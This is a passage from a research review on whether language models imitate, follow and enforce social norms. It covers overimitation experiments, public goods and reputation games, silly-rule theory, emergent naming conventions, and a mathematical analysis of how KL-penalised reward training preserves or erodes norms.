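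This suggests that the stronger models learned from examples, but a norm that suits a model's usual manner would probably also produce a late first breach and few later ones, even if the model learned nothing. That should apply to the weaker models too, so it doesn't easily explain why they showed no relationship. Perhaps the stronger models also find text easier to learn from than positions on a grid.

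All six models often changed course after a rebuke. Jacniacki and Bilski counted a rebuke as "repaired" if the model apologised, retracted or changed its manner within three turns. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 84% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%, and Mistral Medium 3.1, the lowest, 58%. Direct criticism led to repair more often (80%) than mocking imitation (61%). However, an apology doesn't show that a model has learned the rule. The results were also judged by Gemini 3 Flash, which is related to one of the models tested.

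The study also tested opposite norms as a control. Models complied 99% of the time in groups that used informal address, but only 64% of the time in groups that used formal address. The models tend to be informal, so the first result alone might have been mistaken for excellent learning.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues also ran a version of the habit test, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Wynn and colleagues. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an extra behaviour that nobody enforced. When the rule concerned movement, the agents also all left by the same door. When it concerned doors, seats or areas, they also all waited for a step after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored perfectly on six of the eight rules. In the main text, Li and colleagues report that it never identified the extra behaviour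 as the rule, and conclude that simple imitation does not explain its success.

The appendix gives a less reassuring account of the two failures, both of which involved a forbidden door. When the bottom door was forbidden, the model "appears to incorporate the distractor directly". It took the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door. The two accounts are compatible, since a rule about right of way differs from "move once, then wait once", but the model still built a rule out of a meaningless habit. The appendix says the two failures were of different kinds but describes only this one.

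Joint success also does not measure whether the newcomer copied a habit. Waiting after every move breaks no rule about doors or seats, so a newcomer that copied this habit faithfully could still have a perfect joint-success score. On a route of 30 moves, it would lose 3 points for 30 extra waits, compared with 20 points for a single violation. Copying would therefore be worthwhile if the newcomer thought there was more than a 15% chance that the waits were compulsory. Copying the others' use of a shared door, however, would usually have made the newcomer fail its own task, because it had an assigned exit in tests of movement rules.

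In the experiment, then, a widespread habit usually did not stop GPT-5.6 Sol from finding the real rule. It might also have copied irrelevant behaviour, since the two can occur together. In the debates, the modules that were best at following the rule also copied the most habits.

Claude Opus 5's hypotheses suggest that better models don't automatically become more selective. Of the individual rules in its final hypotheses, 43% were spurious and another 29% merely repeated its instructions. For a queue that had to bend left, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and areas to stay out of. It had the highest joint success anyway, probably because many invented restrictions do little harm to someone who obeys them. (GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, including its own, so the comparison between models is less certain than the examples.)

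Even so, some of the difference between the studies may be real. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than any that ran the modules in the debates. The sanctions it received were also more precise, because a red cross marks the move that broke the rule, while a refusal applies to a whole message, which may lack the lightning bolt, the star and "velmish" all at once. And GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to infer the norm, while Direct Edit was instructed to match the group. On the other hand, all the scripted agents in the café shared the extra habit, so it should have looked more like a norm than one debater's quirk did.

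The choice of rules may also have affected the result. Li and colleagues used only rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved perfectly, and these may be the easiest to recognise among other patterns. Because the scores started perfect, they could only fall, so repeating the tests without the habit would show whether the two failures were partly bad luck. Comparing the studies properly would require running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debates and counting how often a newcomer in the café pauses or changes doors because others do.

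### Copied steps in worked examples and code

Models also copy from demonstrations when no community or sanction is involved. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave reasoning models a worked example before a new problem, and found that similar wording in the two could lead the models to copy intermediate steps and even the conclusion. In one case, the example arranged the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. The new problem used the same digits but was about divisibility by 22. The model reused the example's idea of two groups that each add up to about 18, and concluded that the digits in odd and even positions both add up to 18.

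The paper presents this as an error, but the conclusion is correct if the number uses each digit once. The digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums is even. For the number to be divisible by 11, that difference must also be a multiple of 11, which leaves 0 or 22. It can't be 22, because that would need four different digits that add up to 7. The model may have copied the step without understanding it, but the step led to the correct conclusion. Calling a step useless requires checking what it does, as the researchers did with the transparent box.

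*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found something similar in agents that look up records of their earlier tasks. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the record is correct, but an agent that saves records indiscriminately also repeats its mistakes in later tasks. Such an agent is less selective than a child who leaves out an action after hearing "Oops", although its stored mistakes may not be marked as mistakes.

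Training a model's weights on demonstrations can have the same effect. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) fine-tuned a model on long worked solutions after deleting 67% of the reasoning steps. The model then used words associated with reasoning 45 times as often and wrote nine times as much text, but its accuracy didn't improve to match. It had learned the appearance of careful reasoning but little of what makes it work. These words aren't exactly useless steps, since they might help in a complete solution, but they became useless when the researchers removed the reasoning around them.

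Some evidence points the other way. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) trained a model on addition problems surrounded by irrelevant passages of Shakespeare. The model still learned to add, and its accuracy fell only slightly as the amount of Shakespeare increased. But accuracy doesn't show whether the model also learned to copy the irrelevant text, just as a child can copy a useless tap on the lid and still open the box. Shakespeare around a sum is also easier to ignore than a pointless step inside the method, particularly when training rewards the model for getting the sum right.

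The closest evidence from programming concerns bugs. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared how often a bug and its fix appeared in code models' training data with which of the two the models produced. The fixes were more common overall, yet the models tended to reproduce the bugs. The frequency of each version did affect which one the models produced, but simple frequency matching can't explain the overall preference for bugs. The paper suggests that a bug may look natural because it resembles common mistakes elsewhere in human code.

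The copied bugs show that imitation can preserve things the community was trying to get rid of. Nobody on a software team enforces a bug, and the fix is often evidence that somebody objected to it. A model that distinguished norms from regularities would have used that evidence to prefer the fix. Copying bugs isn't a test of overimitation, though, because a bug harms the program, while a comment header has no effect on it.

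### Training a model to pick up rules

Li and colleagues also tested whether reward could teach rule-following in the café. They trained simple networks from scratch, one for each rule, over a million steps. When the reward covered only the goals and the time taken, the networks reached nearly all their goals but had joint success of only 7% to 9%. Adding penalties for violations and collisions raised joint success to just 8% to 13%, and the networks then reached few goals. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they only waited, which reliably avoids breaking most rules.

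The researchers then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a language model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 rules and tested it on 17 others from the same families, such as a new queue shape after training on several others. The training tasks were to pick the hidden rule from a list after reading a history of the café, to choose an efficient move that the rule allowed, and to judge whether someone else's move broke the rule. A final version of the training combined choosing moves with judging them. The 17 rules gave 51 tests in the original café.

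| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success in the café |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 51 (0.0%) |
| Pick the rule | 16.6% → 47.0% | 2 of 51 (3.9%) |
| Choose a move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 1 of 51 (2.0%) |
| Judge others' moves | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0 of 51 (0.0%) |
| Choose and judge | 39.7% → 70.2% | 7 of 51 (13.7%) |

The model learned every training task well enough to apply what it had learned to unfamiliar rules, but this carried over only weakly to a live café. Seven successes compared with none is an improvement, but each result comes from one training run and a handful of tests. Even the best version hardly revised its hypothesis after watching others comply or be penalized.

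These gains don't come from reward alone. Before the reinforcement learning, every version except the one that only judged moves had trained by imitation, on successful games played by other language models. The judging-only version reached no more of its goals in the café than the untrained model did. It could tell a violation from a permitted move about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, yet it broke the rule or missed a goal in every test. Poor navigation explains some of these failures, but the model had also learned to recognise other agents' violations without learning to behave correctly itself.

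## Do models enforce norms or only follow them?

A model can learn to recognise a violation, as one did in the café experiment, and still do nothing about it. When children told a puppet off for skipping a useless step, their protests were better evidence of a norm than their copying of it, because a child who protests treats the step as binding on someone else. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* treats wanting to comply and wanting others to comply, as an end in itself, as part of sincerely endorsing a norm. People who comply only out of fear of punishment follow the norm without endorsing it.

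Following a norm is weak evidence of having absorbed it. Female fruit flies that watch other females choose a mate later prefer males of the same colour, and this preference can spread and become a local tradition. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* uses this case to question whether conformity through social learning is enough for normativity.

But enforcement can have simple causes. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people like the familiar and dislike surprises, so they tend to be unfriendly to anyone who behaves unusually. A language model might do something similar. After a hundred files with a comment header, a file without one is improbable, and a complaint about it may simply be a likely continuation. Familiarity doesn't fully explain the children's protests in Keupp and colleagues' experiment, though. The children who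 first saw how the bell could ring had less reason to find the shortcut strange, yet they protested more when the puppet took it.

Enforcement is more informative when the enforcer has to give something up, since few people will give up much to relieve a mild discomfort. It still isn't conclusive, because people also punish more when an unrelated video has made them angry.

### Paying to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the chance to pay for enforcement. They adapted a public goods game that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had run with people in 2006. Seven agents, all running on the same model, play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joins one of two groups, and only one of these allows sanctions. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pool. The pool grows by a factor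 of 1.6, and the members share it equally. An agent that contributes c tokens in a group of N therefore has

$$\pi_i = (20 - c_i) + \frac{1.6}{N}\sum_j c_j$$

after this stage. If all seven are in one group, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, although the group as a whole gains 0.6. Each agent does best by giving nothing while the others give.

In the group with sanctions, members then get 20 more tokens. One token buys either a reward that gives another member 1 token or a punishment that costs another member 3. Suppose one of two members contributes 15 tokens and the other 5. The pool of 20 becomes 32, so each gets 16, and the larger contributor has 5 + 16 = 21. If it spends one token on a sanction and receives one reward, it adds 20 − 1 + 1 = 20 and finishes with 41. The smaller contributor had 31 after the first stage, and it would take four tokens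 of punishment to wipe out that lead. When everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens. When nobody contributes, each ends with 40. (The average payoffs imply that agents in the other group also received the second 20 tokens. Otherwise there would have been a large bonus just for joining the group with sanctions.)

The table compares four of the nine models and settings with the people in the 2006 experiment. A free rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

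| Players | Mean contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished. The other models without special reasoning training also had no free riders, and all of them rewarded more than they punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that these models understand deterrence.

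However, the ratio is a poor measure of willingness to punish. A group in which everyone contributes 19 tokens has nobody to punish. The human ratio is an average that includes earlier rounds, when there was probably more free riding to react to. GPT-4o is a better test, because it contributed fewer than 15 tokens almost half the time and its agents still didn't punish. But they may all have contributed similar amounts, so that none stood out. Rewards are also better for the group's total, since a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four. A better measure would be how often an agent spends tokens to punish a free rider it sees in its group.

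The stated reasons suggest that even the best norm-follower's cooperation was partly self-interested. One Llama agent gave all 20 tokens, citing the project's earnings, its own payoff, and the effect on others' decisions about rewards and punishments. An o1-mini agent explained that the best strategy was to contribute nothing because the group it had chosen had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation".

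Anagnou and Salge object that the prompt names the public goods game, so the agents may be repeating what they likely read about such games in training. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented the game as a story to Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, the two models' patterns stayed largely the same. The models compared also differ in much besides reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't show why some free ride.

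### Judging those who refuse to help

Giving someone a bad reputation punishes them at no loss to the judge. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 21 models assign reputations. In each of 43,200 prompts, one person either sacrifices something to help another or refuses, and the model calls the first person good or bad. The prompt also includes the model's own earlier opinion of the person in need.

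Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping a person with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing. They disagreed about people with bad reputations. Refusing to help such a person is the only punishment available in this setting, so whether a model approves of the refusal shows whether it approves of enforcement.

Pires and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 agents that judge each other by a single norm. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, and agents tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs. The table lists four norms from earlier theory and the average level of cooperation each produced when all agents agreed on each other's reputations.

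| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern-Judging | bad | good | 0.96 |
| Simple Standing | good | good | 0.75 |
| Image Score | good | bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.24 |

Most of the models fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, and newer and larger versions tended to be closer to Simple Standing. A model near Image Score gives a bad reputation to anyone who withholds help, even from a known cheat, which discourages people from enforcing the norm. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern-Judging, the norm that requires punishment.

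Stern-Judging works badly when people form their own opinions. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is a cheat. An observer who agrees about Bob approves of her, while one who likes Bob thinks badly of her, so each disagreement leads to more. In simulations with private opinions, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's norm. It stayed at a moderate level under Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to Image Score, because observers using that norm don't need an opinion of Bob to judge Ann.

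The researchers also told several models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All of them moved towards Image Score. That rule is reasonable when opinions of others are private, but when reputations are shared it produces less cooperation than Simple Standing, which some of the models had been closer to. The shift seems to reflect the obvious idea that punishing people who refuse to help encourages helping, which overlooks that some refusals are themselves punishments.

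In the two experiments, Llama 3.3 70B approved of people who withheld help from wrongdoers, yet it rarely punished anyone in the public goods game. There may have been nobody to punish, but approving of enforcement is also different from carrying it out. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates the two by asking a model whether it is right to report a case of wrongdoing, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The reputation judgments resemble answers to the first question, and even an answer to the third is only a statement of intent.

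Other simulations let agents act. Anagnou and Salge describe a game by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents decide how much to give one another, and new agents write their strategies after reading advice from the most successful ones. Over ten generations, giving rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those running on GPT-4o. When agents could also give up resources to punish others, the Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, but agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that they ended up with less.

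People also have rules about enforcement itself, called metanorms, which vary substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. In a simulation by Horiguchi and colleagues, summarised by Anagnou and Salge, agents could punish others for failing to punish cheats, and this practice evolved. But when the prompt made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly everyone cheated in two of ten runs, and those who punished cheats were punished for disrupting order. A population that judged by Image Score would treat its enforcers in much the same way.

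### Morals and manners

Sensible enforcement also depends on what kind of rule someone has broken. A reviewer should stop asking for comment headers if the team lead drops that rule, but should keep objecting to leaks of customers' data even if the lead says they are fine.

Most children make a similar distinction by their fourth birthday, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began to tell children short stories about a transgression, such as pushing someone off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. He asked them whether it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it or if it happened at a school in another country. Most children thought that hitting and stealing would still be wrong, because they hurt someone or are unfair, but that chewing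 gum in class or using the teacher's first name was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Critics such as Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt dispute Turiel's definition of morality in terms of harm, justice and rights, because people in non-Western cultures treat many more transgressions as moral.

Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' moral judgments, did poorly in an early test. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave it 16 breaches of convention, including a man putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. Human respondents had rated these 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, but Delphi called 11 of them "wrong" and none a matter of discretion. Turiel's children also called breaches of convention wrong, so using the word isn't itself a mistake, but Delphi used it to condemn behaviour that people merely found odd.

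*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some more recent models conflate different kinds of good. Its test items vary both morality and grammar, whose rules are among the most conventional. People's ratings keep the two largely separate. As a sentence about taking the elevator became less grammatical, its average grammar rating fell from 9.57 to −6.98, while its moral rating fell only from 1.10 to 0.17.

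The models that Liga and colleagues tested could name the kind of standard at stake, and their answers often weighted harm to others more heavily than the same harm to oneself. This fits Turiel's idea that moral rules concern harm to others, whereas harm to oneself is a matter of prudence.

However, sorting phrases by subject is easier than Turiel's test. A model could learn from text that theft belongs with morals and pyjamas with manners, yet not learn that permission matters for manners but not for morals. To test enforcement, an experimenter could have a model review a file that lacks a required header, then tell it that the team lead has dropped the requirement and see whether it withdraws its objection. A second file could contain a harmful shortcut that the lead has also approved. A model that withdrew both objections would be deferring to authority, and one that withdrew neither would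 be treating the header as a moral matter.

### What pointless rules are for

A model may have reason to keep a header even if it does nothing for the program. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that pointless rules can benefit a group. They call these rules "silly", as opposed to "important" rules, which bring someone else a direct material benefit when people comply. Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned to make arrows from hunting results would drop most of these practices. But the one man who made his arrows differently, extra long and with bright feathers, was mocked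 and didn't socialise with the rest of the village.

Their explanation is that silly rules provide information. In their model, group members repeatedly meet in pairs, one as the potential victim of a rule-breaker and the other as a bystander. Some members always punish violations and the rest never do. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers lose a small amount each time to show that they are punishers.

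Members estimate the share of punishers from what they have seen. After α punishers and β non-punishers, counting whatever they believed at the start, the estimate is

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

With starting values of 30 and 20, the estimate is 0.6, and one meeting with a non-punisher barely lowers it, to 0.59. If something shakes the members' confidence and the values fall to 1.2 and 0.8, the estimate is still 0.6, but a single non-punisher lowers it to 0.4, and the group no longer looks worth staying in. If nine meetings in ten involve silly rules, only one observation in ten puts members at risk, so they can find out at little risk that the group is sound.

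In simulations of this kind of shock, when the burden of enforcement was low, about 75% of groups in which nine out of ten rules were silly survived the whole period shown, keeping half their members on average. Surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers really had dropped below half, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was better for their members. But when members were already confident, silly rules only added to the burden of enforcement, and if that burden was high enough, they destroyed the group.

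These results depend on the assumption that the same people enforce both kinds of rule. If the colleagues who insist on headers are no more likely than others to stop dangerous code, watching them gives no evidence about whether the team is safe.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* and had agents learn to enforce from scratch. The agents were small neural networks trained on reward, with no human behaviour to imitate. Eight at a time moved around a grid eating berries, which came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous and, after a delay of 100 steps, reduced the value of any berries the agent then ate to 1 point. Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the target.

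One condition had no taboos. In another, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others, and punishing an agent marked this way earned the punisher a net 15 points. In the third, eating a harmless berry was also taboo.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without taboos, but with taboos they first became good at punishing and then learned to avoid the taboo berries. The extra, pointless taboo made this learning faster and steadier. Agents with two taboo berries eventually ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, and spent less time poisoned. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but none with two did. The second taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of learning, because punishing agents for eating a harmless berry is wasteful. *Spurious normativity enhances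 learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a 2022 paper from the same line of work, also concludes that apparently pointless rules can improve welfare indirectly.

So reward alone can teach enforcement when enforcement is rewarded. This environment specified what was taboo, marked the offenders and rewarded those who punished them, but few coding tasks reward a model for objecting to a missing header.

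Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open what happens to a human group when many artificial agents join it and don't help to enforce its silly rules. On their account, members would have fewer chances to see whether people still enforce them. A model that always writes the header but never asks anyone else for it could have this effect. They also warn against the opposite error of treating every enforced rule as equally important. A system that does this will cut back on all the rules equally when compliance becomes burdensome, when it should give up the silly ones first.

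### When does a group of models have a norm?

The discussion so far concerns whether a model enforces rules that people or experimenters supply. Anagnou and Salge ask when a group of models has a norm of its own, and propose three tests that don't depend on what goes on inside the agents.

The regularity test checks whether the agents' behaviour becomes more alike. Anagnou and Salge use "stake" for anything an agent acts as if it cares about, and the maintenance test removes the agents' ability to affect one another's stakes. If the regularity then disappears, the agents' reactions were sustaining it. The multiple-equilibria test runs the system many times from similar starting points to see whether different runs settle on different behaviour.

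They illustrate the last test with two kinds of trading software. Firms that compete to react first to price changes all end up as fast as technology allows. Between Chicago and New York, a special cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Competition drives this, but it can end in only one way, so it isn't a norm. In a simulated market, by contrast, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish any undercutting with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with the same setup, they settled on different prices. The berry taboo would presumably fail this test, because the environment fixed which berries were forbidden.

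The conformity experiments fail the maintenance test because the "other participants" are lines of text that can't react. Anagnou and Salge therefore class the models' conformity as an emulated regularity. But they think the model has an emulated stake, meaning training has left it acting as though agreement mattered. If other agents could reward agreement or punish dissent, a real norm might form around that stake. Experiments that announce a payoff can't show this, because the payoff itself gives the model a stake.

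The naming game is the best-known experiment with such a payoff. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent picked one of ten letters as a name, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same one and losing 50 if not. It could see its last five games but didn't know it belonged to a larger population. Groups running on three of the four models agreed on a single name within about 15 rounds, and the fourth took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In one analysis with two names, an agent that had succeeded in its first game repeated the name 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed switched 97.3% of the time. Ashery and colleagues report that the results also hold for models without fine-tuning, so post-training isn't necessary for this kind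 of coordination.

Anagnou and Salge judge that the naming game passes all three tests. Agents converge, each can make its partner lose points, and different runs end with different names, although some names win more often than others. But they infer maintenance from the rules of the game. Testing it would require removing the points and changing nothing else. The agents would still see which names their partners had been using, and since language models readily continue a pattern, they might converge anyway, which would mean the points had not been sustaining the convention.

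A follow-up by Flint and colleagues, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), complicates the third verdict. As Anagnou and Salge describe it, the researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word in a competing pair after different histories, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations. Small groups could settle on either word. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word, because interaction amplified the agents' slight preferences. The threshold ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

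Under the multiple-equilibria test, the same practice is therefore a norm in a small group but not in a large one. This is odd if we want to know whether agents hold each other to a rule, because the penalty for a mismatch is the same in both. In the larger group, the other word would still work equally well, and in some cases it would be stable if everyone started with it. Growth changes how predictable the outcome is, which matters to anyone trying to steer such groups, but it doesn't make the agents less able to sanction one another.

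Anagnou and Salge hold that models only emulate norms, though they accept that preference training is social maintenance. They contrast this training with teaching a dog to sit for a treat. The dog already wants the treat, whereas the model's only stake is the reward that its developer designed. Training leaves the model with a habit of acting as though pleasing the user mattered. They would therefore apply the maintenance test to deployed models as a group.

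The contrast with the dog adds little to this argument, since their own definition accepts stakes that come from training. The stronger point is that there may be nobody in the deployed group who reacts to conformity. That point is less clear-cut when people stay involved. Models in Jacniacki and Bilski's group chats often changed their manner after a rebuke, so others could affect their behaviour within a conversation. A rebuke doesn't alter the weights of a model already in use, but developers may train later versions on new human judgments, in which case people still maintain a behaviour from one version to the next.

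When several agents are trained together, each agent's actions can change the others' rewards while they are all still learning, as the punishing beam did among the berry-eaters. The agents themselves therefore maintain the norms during training.

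## How fast should reward training wear a norm away?

Reward can sustain a norm, as it did among the berry-eating agents, but most rewards for coding or mathematics don't depend on whether the model follows norms. Suppose a base model has learned from human text to thank people for bug reports, and 90% of its replies thank the reporter before giving a fix. Its developers now train it with a reward for fixes that work. How much of the courtesy will remain?

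### Where training with a KL penalty ends

Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one and β sets the price of moving. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and large when the trained model favours answers that the starting model rarely gave.

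Let p₀ be the share of replies that contain thanks before training, p the share afterwards, and Δ the reward that a reply gains by including them. The part of the objective that depends on p is

$$p\Delta - \beta\left[p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

and setting its slope to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of thanks by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the change in reward from including thanks. If including thanks lowers the reward by 0.1, perhaps because the developers penalize length, and β is 0.05, the factor is exp(−2), or about 0.135. The odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, so the probability of thanks falls from 90% to about 55%.

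| Effect of thanks on reward | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.1 | 84.5% | 54.9% | 5.7% |
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Earns 0.1 | 93.7% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

At the optimum, then, the model keeps norms that don't affect reward, loses those that lower it and strengthens those that raise it. Only the ratio of Δ to β matters, so halving the penalty β has the same effect as doubling the lost reward Δ.

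The same reasoning applies to any set of answers. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this reading, the neutral courtesy survives because the reward provides no evidence for or against it. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies the formula with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

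The earlier result for thanks assumes that every reply with thanks loses 0.1 reward. Suppose instead that a working fix earns 1, and that including thanks lowers the chance of a working fix from 80% to 70%. Training can then remove failing replies, with or without thanks, and keep the working ones. At β = 0.05, about 89% of replies end up including thanks, instead of 55%. A penalty on every reply therefore reduces a norm much more than an occasional failure does.

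A norm can wear away even in the neutral case. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, proved that a trait keeps its average level at the optimum if it is statistically independent of success in the starting model. Otherwise, the change depends on how the two vary together. Suppose half of the starting model's replies fix the bug, and thanks appear in 80% of those and in all the failing ones. The overall rate is 90%, but training on success with a small β brings it down to 80%, even if the thanks never caused a failure.

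### Weak penalties and unfinished training

Current penalties are often far weaker than those in the table. Cho and colleagues used coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001, and *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) sets the coefficient to zero. Training programs differ in how they average the penalty over tokens, so these values are not exactly comparable with the β above. At β = 0.001, the courtesy would fall from 90% to 0.04% even if it lowered the reward by only 0.01.

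However, that is where training would end if it ran to completion, and developers usually stop well before. To estimate the speed, let ℓ be the log-odds of thanks, let c be their cost, and suppose that training without a penalty adjusts ℓ directly to raise the average reward. Then

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = -c\,p(1-p)$$

Doubling the reward penalty for a courtesy halves the time it takes to fall to 50% of replies. The starting level matters more. A courtesy that starts at 99% takes about 8 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 90%, and one that starts at 99.9% takes about 76 times as long. Since reward training can't reinforce replies that the model never writes, a nearly universal norm could survive a long period of training, even if further training would eventually remove it.

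### Can a neutral norm drift?

Without the penalty, a neutral courtesy, like the tap on the box, doesn't affect the training objective. Two theoretical results conflict on how training would affect it.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that, under certain conditions, reward training converges to the successful policy closest in KL to the starting one. This would leave the neutral courtesy at 90%. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the commoner of two equally good outcomes tends to crowd out the other. In their model, two outcomes with probabilities p₁ and p₂ change according to

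$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = p_1 a_1 - p_2 a_2$$

where a is the amount by which an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. Suppose the model gives a working fix with thanks 45% of the time, a working fix without them 5% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Both working replies earn the same, but the one with thanks gets nine times the push because it is nine times as common. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, almost 99% of the working replies contain thanks. If the courtesy had started at 10%, it would have fallen to about 1%.

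The results differ because they describe different updates. The theorem from Shenfeld and colleagues covers repeated steps that reweight the model's answers by reward, which preserves the proportions among successful answers. Sinha and colleagues adjust one number for each complete reply, in small steps. If thanks and correctness had separate numbers, reward would not push the thanks in either direction. A language model falls between these last two cases because it chooses the thanks and the fix at different tokens but uses the same weights for both.

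Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a formula for the effect of shared weights. When training updates the model on one answer j, the log-probability of another answer i changes by roughly

$$\eta\,A_j\,K_{ij}$$

where η is the learning rate, A is the reward signal and K measures how similarly the two answers depend on the weights. For correct solutions to mathematics problems, K was much more positive between solutions that used the same method than between those that used different ones. These were methods rather than manners, but a courtesy that mostly accompanies one way of solving a problem could plausibly rise or fall with it.

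A KL penalty opposes this drift, but a weak one may not prevent it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with unreliable rewards and finds that the share of bad answers goes to zero or one without the penalty, but settles in between with any positive penalty weight β. If β is very small, the share can still settle close to zero or one.

### How far reward training moves real models

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their theory by training copies of a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They trained some copies by rewarding correct answers, with no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning. Reward training left scores on six benchmarks of older skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened old ones. The KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task accounted for 71%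 of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reward training did, so reward itself was not crucial. Reward training seems to change a model less because it uses answers the model already gives, whereas demonstrations can come from anywhere. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that task-reward training mostly chose among tokens the base model already ranked highly, while supervised fine-tuning more often promoted unlikely ones.

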